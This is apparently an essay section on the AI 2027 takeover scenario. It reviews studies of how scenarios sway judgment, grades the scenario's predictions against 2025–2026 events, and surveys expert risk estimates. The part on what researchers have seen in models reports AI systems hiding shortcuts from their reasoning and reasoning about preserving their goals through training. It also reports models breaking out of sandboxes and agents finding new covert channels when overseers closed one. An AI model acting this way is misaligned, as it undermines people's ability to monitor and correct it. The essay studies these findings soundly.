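Imagining an event can also change what people do. In a study published in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter approached homeowners in Tempe, Arizona, who would soon be able to get cable television. The researchers told some of them about its advantages and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those advantages. Those who imagined them thought they were more likely to subscribe than the others did. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47 percent of those who had imagined it signed up, compared with about 20 percent of the others.

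A homeowner can make this prediction come true by filling in a form, but nobody can bring about an intelligence explosion so easily. The result is more relevant to readers who control some of the events in a scenario, such as an official who can fund a national AI project or an executive who can skip a round of safety tests.

### Less confident, or just more credulous?

Consultants often recommend scenario planning to correct overconfidence. Researchers usually test this by asking people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true figure, such as next year's profit margin, and checking whether the range widens after they have worked with scenarios. In Schoemaker's experiments, business students gave wider ranges afterwards, which fits his view that vivid stories counteract overconfidence.

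Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that psychology students became more confident in long-range forecasts of things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago after reading scenarios, the opposite of Schoemaker's result. Unlike Schoemaker, they had a control group that read no scenarios. Their students also knew less about the subjects they were forecasting. Either difference could explain why the results conflict.

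Even where scenarios do widen people's ranges, this helps only if the ranges were too narrow. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenarios can overcorrect. He had experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) recounts that their probabilities added up to about 100 percent beforehand, as they should when only one of the outcomes can happen. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158 percent. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so their forecasts had become both less consistent and less accurate.

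Suppose an expert gives four such futures probabilities of 50, 45, 35 and 28 percent, which add up to 158. Dividing each by 1.58 reduces the total to 100 and gives about 32, 28, 22 and 18 percent, but the expert still doesn't know which of the four stories had seemed too convincing. Someone who reads five AI scenarios one at a time and finds each fairly likely could easily have the same problem.

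Tetlock called people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who explain everything with one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, while the hedgehogs dismissed the strange hypotheticals and kept their estimates. Open-minded researchers who have spent years imagining AI takeovers may be prone to the same error, but these experiments didn't include them.

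### Experts with real decisions to make

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts rather than students, who have little at stake when they answer questions about world population. American transport agencies had invited these executives, planners and other specialists to help set priorities for the next 30 years. At three workshops, the experts assessed possible investments in ports, railways and roads before seeing any scenario and again after discussing several.

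At the second workshop, 69.5 percent of the judgements changed, but average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty. The first workshop also showed no overall change in confidence, which fits neither Schoemaker's result nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

Each expert spent the morning on one scenario before hearing about the others. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in the investment's favour. When the group considered an investment wasteful in its scenario, 69 percent of the changes were against it. Working on a scenario affected which investments the experts wanted, even though nobody had told them that it was the most likely future. Experts who had been certain of a judgement beforehand were much less likely to change it.

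After seeing several scenarios, by contrast, experts shifted toward more flexible strategies. At the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent. Support for one of the more flexible strategies nearly doubled, to 23 percent. This is some of the best evidence for using several contrasting scenarios, but it isn't conclusive. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect, and the experts could see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. The experts also weren't accountable for the results of their advice.

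If officials react the same way, a government team that reads only *AI 2027* will probably come to favour measures that would help in that story, such as better security against Chinese spies. A team that also considers a future in which AI progress stalls might prefer measures it can expand or drop later.

### Does thinking in scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

The largest test of accuracy came from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe its first year, which began with 2,246 participants. About 1,600 of them gave probabilities directly, and the researchers randomly assigned this group to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The other participants traded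 in prediction markets and were not part of this comparison.

The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Everyone then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before 2012.

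Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. The scores below are for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

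| Training | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the conditions, people trained in scenarios did better than people with no training, and people trained in probability did best. The differences were modest but unlikely to be due to chance, and the training took only 45 minutes. In the second year the researchers kept the probability course and dropped the scenario course.

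This seems to conflict with the exercise about Canada, which made experts less accurate. A likely explanation is that the scenario course also warned people about the errors found by Tetlock, one of the researchers who ran the tournament. These included predicting too much change and giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Imagining more futures may help people if they also check that their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

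The tournament is weaker evidence about AI. Its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and participants could see their scores, whereas a forecast about superintelligence may take years to resolve. Probability training also depends on finding similar past events, so it would help less with an AI takeover than with smaller questions, such as how often governments have kept promises to pause weapons programmes.

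### "Plausible" and "probable"

Most scenario methods ask people for plausible futures, on the theory that this frees them from thinking only about probable ones. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this theory in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025). They showed 264 online participants diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and COVID-19 deaths, along with the latest figures. The participants then gave a high and a low value for a future date. The instructions asked each group for either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

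For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was only just statistically significant for house prices and was not significant for COVID-19 deaths. "Surprising" produced wider ranges for both topics.

If planners understand the words as the participants did, a workshop that asks for plausible AI futures may get little more than the futures its members already expect. Asking them what would surprise them would be an easy change. But the participants were members of the public who worked alone for about 20 minutes, without the days of argument in a real scenario project. Derbyshire and colleagues also measured the width of the ranges, not their accuracy, and anyone can widen a range by naming absurd numbers.

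### The arithmetic of AI stories

Sceptics often use the conjunction rule against AI scenarios. If a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance of happening. A reader who remembers that each step seemed reasonable could easily guess 50 percent or more.

Defenders reply that the result depends heavily on how likely each step is, and that a story describes only one way its ending could happen.

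| Assumption | Probability of the ending |
|---|---|
| One route with ten steps at 80 percent each | 11 percent |
| One route with ten steps at 95 percent each | 60 percent |
| Five independent routes at 11 percent each | 43 percent |
| Five such routes that share their first five steps | 28 percent |

In the third row, each route has about an 89 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.89 to the fifth power, or about 57 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 43 percent, even though each route is unlikely to succeed on its own.

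The critic's mistake in leaving out the other routes is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a wider set of errors. Another of these errors is to judge each step by today's conditions instead of those the earlier steps would create. An AI company may seem unlikely to stop checking its systems' work today, but much more likely to do so if those systems have outperformed its staff for a year and a rival is two months behind. Critics may also split a scenario into too many steps. If a step with an 80 percent chance is split into three equally likely smaller steps, each should get about 93 percent. Someone who gives each of them 80 percent ends up with 51 percent for all three.

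In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't prove the method wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. The doubtful part was giving him the same odds at every stage, because a candidate who has survived the first five is clearly stronger than he looked at the start.

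The defenders' arithmetic can also mislead, because five takeover routes are rarely independent. Most of them need AI that is misaligned and that people fail to correct. If the routes share their first five steps, the total falls to 28 percent, and if they share all ten, there is only one route. Tetlock's experts also kept listing more routes, and their probabilities then added up to 158 percent. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people overestimate the chance that a plan made of likely steps will succeed, and underestimate the chance of an outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Safety researchers can apply this warning to the plan to keep control of AI, and their critics can apply it to an AI's plan to take over.

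Readers can check such an estimate by applying the same method to the opposite outcome. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also needs many things to go right, from the committee's vote to a training method that works within months. If someone multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets 11 percent for the takeover and 11 percent for the slowdown, either other futures account for the remaining 78 percent or the estimates for the steps were too low.

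The conjunction rule is a strong argument against expecting *AI 2027* to come true in every detail, though its authors don't expect that either. It counts against a takeover by any route only when applied to steps that every route needs, which excludes details such as the month in which spies steal a model. Joseph Carlsmith tried to include only necessary steps in the six premises whose probabilities he multiplied to get 5 percent.

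### Attaching forecasts to stories

*Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) proposes combining scenarios with forecasting, so that each makes up for a weakness of the other. To do this, planners write several scenarios, then ask forecasters clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show early which future is becoming more likely (Axios, *A new science of prediction*, 2020).

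The best questions are about events that are much more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose a planner thinks a fast and a slow AI future are equally likely. If an event has an 80 percent chance in the fast future and a 20 percent chance in the slow one, its occurrence would raise the probability of the fast future from 50 to 80 percent. If the chances were 60 and 50 percent, that probability would rise only to about 55 percent.

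RAND's forecasting team and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned this idea into a five-step procedure, described in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Subject experts identify the forces that are both important and uncertain, as in the two-by-two method, and forecasters then answer questions about them. One example question is how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. The tournament results give some reason to expect the procedure to work better than scenarios alone, but they came from separate courses, so they don't show what the two methods achieve together.

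### When a scenario changes what happens

A scenario is self-fulfilling if people's responses to it make its events more likely, and self-defeating if they make those events less likely. For example, a forecast that a bank will collapse can cause the collapse if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

AI scenarios reach people who could have such an effect. JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, officials have played out AI crises in RAND's exercises, and staff from the leading AI companies have joined the AI Futures Project's games. Sarma and colleagues write that models of AI timelines and takeoff increasingly shape expectations and investment. The transport workshops showed that a single scenario can shift experts' advice, and the cable television study showed that imagining something can change behaviour. Other researchers have repeatedly found that people are more likely to do something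 after predicting that they will.

A much bigger claim is that stories about a race between the United States and China encourage the two countries to race. One plausible mechanism is that a story makes each government less confident that the other will pause. Suppose each would rather pause than race, but only if it believes there is at least a 70 percent chance that the other will pause too. If a widely read story lowers both governments' estimates from 75 to 65 percent, both will race, and the story will seem to have been right. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments described here tested whether a story has ever had this effect on a government.

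The same story could also discourage a race. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both countries lose and nearly everyone dies, so a reader might conclude that winning isn't worth much. Another reader might decide that the Americans in the story were careless and that a better-run project should go even faster. The effect probably depends on whether readers think their own side could control its AI.

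Self-defeating scenarios are harder to judge after the event. If *AI 2027* frightened companies into checking their systems more carefully and no takeover followed, it might look like a false alarm even though it had helped. Anyone whose prediction failed could use this excuse, so they would need evidence that the scenario changed somebody's decision. Meeting minutes or an official's testimony would be much better evidence than sales or page views.

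The experiments described here used material about floods, Canada, ports, elections and house prices, not advanced AI, and most of the participants were students or members of the public. Researchers could test AI stories by randomly assigning officials to read the race ending, the slowdown ending, a plain list of the claims in one of them, or nothing. They could then ask the officials, right away and again six months later, how likely a takeover is and whether the government should seek a pause. If the plain list changed people's minds as much as the story did, the change would be due to the information rather than the vivid detail.

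## Comparison with events: which predictions have held up

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so by December 2026 readers could compare twenty months of its story with real events. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it includes many dates and quantities to allow later checks of how fast real events were following the same path.

### How to grade a dated story

In February 2026, AI Futures Project published its first comparison of the AI 2027 scenario with events, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gives each quantity a pace multiplier, which is how fast the quantity moved in reality relative to the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving at half the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best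 model reached 74.5 percent. On a simple reckoning, that is a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

The project grouped 15 such predictions into categories, averaged each category, and then averaged those results to get about 65 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The forecasters preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, and they did not want those seven to dominate the result. They are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power.

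Suppose, for example, that all seven computing predictions are exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, are at half pace. The average over predictions is then 73 percent, but the average over the five categories is 60 percent.

Dividing the time to an event in the scenario by the graded pace converts the grade into a date. *AI 2027* has the takeoff last through 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65 percent of that pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51.

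| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The AI Futures Project published only the range in the first row, late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

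The method assumes that real events will follow the story's path at a steady fraction of its speed. That is doubtful for a story about a feedback loop, because a small delay in reaching the point where AI speeds up research could cause a longer delay afterwards. The method also works only for events that happen, so if China never merges its AI companies, no multiplier can describe the error.

### Hits and misses

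| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecasts in a survey about AI progress in 2025 were, like the story's, too high for the SWE-bench score and too low for AI companies' revenue. According to Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress*, respondents expected the score to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, and it reached 81. They predicted only about half of the companies' combined revenue.

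METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete reliably, grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's April 2025 model that matched the story's dates. But they grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the project's originally published graph, which contained an error.

The speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, was graded in February at 17 percent of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project considers this arguably too harsh. When the scenario came out, METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, and the scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario put the multiplier at 1.3 at the start and 1.6 by the end of the year, when it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.35. The real gain of 0.25 is 83 percent of the predicted 0.3, but measured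 from the mistaken starting point of 1.3, the gain is only 0.05, or 17 percent of the prediction.

The assessment of this quantity has since reversed. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate for Anthropic and put the speed-up five months ahead of the story. Most of the apparent large miss in February came from uncertainty about the actual speed-up at the time, and METR's wide range means much of that uncertainty remains.

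The size of OpenBrain's lead matters more to the plot than a test score arriving later than predicted, so AI Futures Project wrote its later version with two American rivals close behind OpenBrain. A commenter on the February grading complained that the project had not said which real company was in the lead, and doubted that any company led overall, because each was ahead in something different.

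The story correctly describes companies training their models to follow a written specification, but the AI Futures Project admits that this was already true when it published. Its description of AI agents in 2025 as impressive but unreliable, expensive and not yet widely used was a real prediction, and it was broadly right. Its claim that chatbots would stop having extreme outbursts unless users provoked them is harder to judge, because when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, it did so partly because of what users had asked it.

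### The second grading

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the story's pace, with 75 percent as their single figure. At that pace, coding would be automated in mid-2027. Some of the increase may be due to a change in what they counted. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench score, and the late-2025 computing predictions because these were old.

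The forecasters' largest numerical error was about public attention. They predicted that AI would become much more prominent in people's minds, but the survey they chose to measure this showed no change. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year before. A commenter trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and the forecasters accepted that their impressions were biased. They also noted that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so the error is little evidence about their dates. It is more relevant to the story's plot, in which public anger puts pressure on the government after the leak about Agent-4.

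The story's other big error was about China. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and making computing power a priority. Lifland and his co-authors thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. The story was more accurate in putting China about six months behind the United States. One index of AI capability suggested four months, though the forecasters suspected that the true gap was larger.

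They also marked down the prediction about security. In the story, OpenBrain can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by this point. But Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet protect themselves against their own AI agents, a threat that the story's security standard did not clearly cover.

### Who grades whom

Most of the people who have graded *AI 2027* wrote it, worked on it or admire it. The forecasters behind FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) had contributed to the original scenario's timelines research, although they had not expected a superhuman coder until 2032. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the 2025 survey jointly with the AI Futures Project.

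An online tracker follows 53 predictions from the story. Its creator, an AI adviser in Hamburg, has no connection with the authors, but he built it because the story alarmed him and his acquaintances dismissed it. AI agents collect the evidence, and he approves each change to a prediction's status.

| Status in April 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
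| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Of the 53 predictions, 27 were doing well, which is 51 percent of the total or 87 percent of the 31 with a clear verdict. The tracker uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as a reference point, so its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits. We can't rank it against the tracker, because a forecaster can raise a hit rate by predicting things that are more likely to happen.

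There is little sign that the authors graded themselves leniently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an impressed reader, concluded that reality was behind the story by "weeks, not months". The reader used a score of 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's model Opus 4.1, whereas the authors used 74.5. The higher scores in such comparisons come from letting a model try each problem many times and choose its best answer. The reader also compared a prediction about one version of a computer-use test with results on a corrected version.

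Commenters also pointed out that being a month late is a bigger error than it sounds for a forecast made only four or five months ahead. If something takes five months instead of four, it is moving at 80 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months before the story's takeoff would stretch by more than five months.

Another commenter argued that a story of this kind should be expected to run late because its writer gives each step its most likely duration. A step that should take three months can't finish more than three months early, but it can overrun by years, so the delays usually outweigh the gains. By this argument, events would move at somewhat less than 100 percent of the predicted pace even if every step had been judged well.

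A single average can also hide uneven progress. In *Hurtling Through 2026* (August 2026), another forecaster found mathematics well ahead of their own predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on track. One forecast could not be settled because people disagreed about whether AI agents, which had found publishable mathematical results, could have written the papers themselves.

### Governments and companies

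Many steps in the story are not numerical predictions. In April 2026, FutureSearch compared several of them with the news and found the parallels unnerving, but acknowledged that forecasters have no good way to measure the resemblance.

Its main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, as Agent-1's does in the story. But *AI 2027* places Agent-1 in late 2025, and the creator of the tracker matched Mythos Preview to Agent-2, which appears in January 2027. Mythos Preview therefore came a few months later than the story predicts if it is compared with Agent-1, or nine months earlier if it is compared with Agent-2.

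Anthropic limited the model to about 40 organisations, which were to use it for defence. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself and tells almost nobody about it. The public can't use the model in either case, but Anthropic behaved rather differently by announcing the dangerous ability and sharing the model with those who could repair the damage.

The story matches events even less closely on politics. In it, the Defense Department signs contracts with OpenBrain, and the two grow steadily closer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the following February, after it refused to drop certain limits on the use of its models, the defence secretary declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge blocked the order. FutureSearch compares the dispute to a passage in which OpenBrain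 sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In both, concern about safety is treated as disloyalty, but a public court fight between the government and an AI company would have changed the story considerably.

The US government also intervened in model releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that the government would take control of some decisions about the strongest models, but this happened earlier than in the scenario, where the government sets up an oversight committee in October 2027.

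The pauses of 2026 are harder to fit into the story. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. Neither company waited for a committee, and both had rivals close behind. This is evidence that competition does not rule out every pause. It is weak evidence about the choice in the story, because a company loses very little by stopping for eleven days, while stopping in the story might mean losing the lead to China for good.

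### What researchers have seen in the models

*AI 2027* treats readable reasoning as a turning point. Researchers now track a broader property, monitorability, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

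The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one of its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. *AI 2027* describes the same trend but attributes it to a single design change in March 2027, which causes people to lose sight of the reasoning. The real models still write much of their reasoning in words but rely on it less.

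A mistake at Google produced something close to the story's account of Agent-3, whose training rewards whatever looks good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Researchers who had looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google noticed the problem, published the result and gave it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

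Some models also reason about their own training, as Agent-4 does when it plans to keep its goals from being changed. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that this Chinese model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour during training will affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo worries that the same reasoning would protect bad goals equally well. Agent-4 goes much further, because it protects its own goals rather than those it thinks its developers want.

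In the story, the safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to survive outside the company if it escaped. By mid-2026 METR had examined the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This conclusion is about starting such a deployment, which is much easier than keeping it going while the company searches for it.

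Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes tests in which models deceived people and hid what they had done without being told to. It also reports that a group of OpenAI's agents left one another messages in a database and found another channel when researchers closed that one. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* begins with a similar measure, when OpenBrain cuts the shared memory of Agent-4's copies. The institute often removes a model's usual restrictions before testing it, so its results are better evidence of what a model may do under pressure than of how often customers would see that behaviour.

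Other results are evidence against the story. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, in tests using a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests meant to tempt it. If training made each generation harder to control, we would expect such behavior to become more common as models became more capable, but the rate for Mythos fell by more than nine-tenths.

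A defender of the story could answer that Agent-3 also seemed to improve during training and might only have become better at lying. Mythos 5.2 says more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The answer is a fair warning, but it doesn't support the story. If rising misbehaviour is taken as a sign of misalignment and falling misbehaviour as a sign of concealment, neither result can count against the idea.

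### What a match is worth

The early matches are weak evidence for *AI 2027* over its critics' views, because some critics expected the same events. Marcus's sharply critical *The “AI 2027” Scenario* did not dispute the unreliable agents of 2025, but objected that each later step was less likely than the one before. A sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* expected to disagree with the scenario only from the start of 2027, when its Agent-2 makes human help with AI research useful but no longer necessary.

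Suppose a believer had given the events of 2025 a 90 percent chance and a sceptic had given them 80 percent. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the believer by only 53 to 47. The early matches do count against people who expected AI to stall in 2025, since the trends in revenue, computing power and coding continued.

Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 story was when he wrote it, because *AI 2027* also includes predictions about an intelligence explosion. His good record of predicting ordinary AI progress is therefore limited evidence that he is right about what follows it.

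Rival forecasts with dates make a better test. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or coders and will not greatly speed up software projects. It rejects the claim in *AI 2027* that by July 2027 developers will be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a month. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that he agreed with most of the list as a median forecast, because the story was faster than about 80 percent of the futures he had considered likely. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at one company, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

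Even if the fast forecast proved clearly right, the endings would remain open, because AI's ability to do research does not show whether it would turn on people. No observation has yet tested the takeover prediction, and a test based on everyday life may not be possible until very late. In the race ending, life is good until the middle of 2030, so someone who graded the story in 2029 by prosperity alone would find much the same world in both endings. Telling them apart would require knowing what the AI was trying to do, and the British institute's results suggest that this is becoming harder to find out.

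## Surveys and expert reviews: how likely researchers think the scenarios are

No event has yet tested the takeover prediction, so every estimate of its probability rests on judgement. Several groups have collected these judgements from safety researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. In one 2023 project, the median estimate of the risk from AI was 0.1 percent among sceptics and 25 percent among people worried about it, and two months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

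### Which catastrophe would it be?

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of these scenarios was the cause.

| Scenario | What happens |
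|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's account. |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story. |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue what people can measure instead of what they want, as in Christiano's first story. |
| War | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI. |
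| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war. |
| Other | Anything else |

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other", but individual answers varied widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. Medians can be similar even when respondents don't think the scenarios are about equally likely. For example, if three researchers each gave 70 percent to a different one of three scenarios and 15 percent to the other two, the median for every scenario would be 15 percent, even though each researcher had a clear favourite.

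Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

The question assumed an AI catastrophe, so these figures don't show how likely respondents thought a takeover was. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the first three scenarios, which involve misaligned AI. If that person put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10 percent, the chance of one caused by misaligned AI would be 5 percent.

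The questionnaire had other flaws. The scenarios overlapped, and an AI-enabled coup had no category of its own. The definition of a catastrophe "due to AI" also covered a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. Clarke and colleagues accepted that they should have made this clearer and asked readers to treat the results with caution.

The survey is now mostly of historical interest, since its respondents had never seen ChatGPT or a capable AI agent. Well before *AI 2027* retold much of Bostrom's scenario, 69 percent of these specialists said they had come to think it less likely since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some of them may have changed their view only because they came to expect a different catastrophe first.

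### Who answers

In surveys that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, and technical researchers at around 7 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that people who found the subject silly may not have replied.

This kind of selection can change a result a great deal. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20 percent and the other 800 put it at 2 percent, so the average across all of them is 5.6 percent. If 60 percent of the more worried group reply but only 15 percent of the others do, the survey will have 120 answers from each group, and its average will be 11 percent.

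Clarke and colleagues had a different selection problem. They asked 135 safety and governance researchers which scenarios they found most likely, and many of these researchers had chosen to work on the subject because they thought the danger was serious. Even if all 135 had replied, the survey wouldn't have shown what AI researchers in general believed.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people with different views estimated the long-term risks to humanity, with incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says that 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

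According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the specialists put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of human extinction at 6 percent. The superforecasters' figures were 9 and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Neither group changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Karger and colleagues also note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

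The first observation is weak evidence of bias. Someone who expected AI to become dangerous only after it surpassed people would also have made ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is better evidence, because the worried participants misjudged something the organisers could check.

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the short-term questions. The specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so we can't settle the dispute by trusting whoever forecasts better. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably but did not clearly beat extending past trends. This is a reason to be cautious about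 takeover forecasts, since there is no past trend to extend.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

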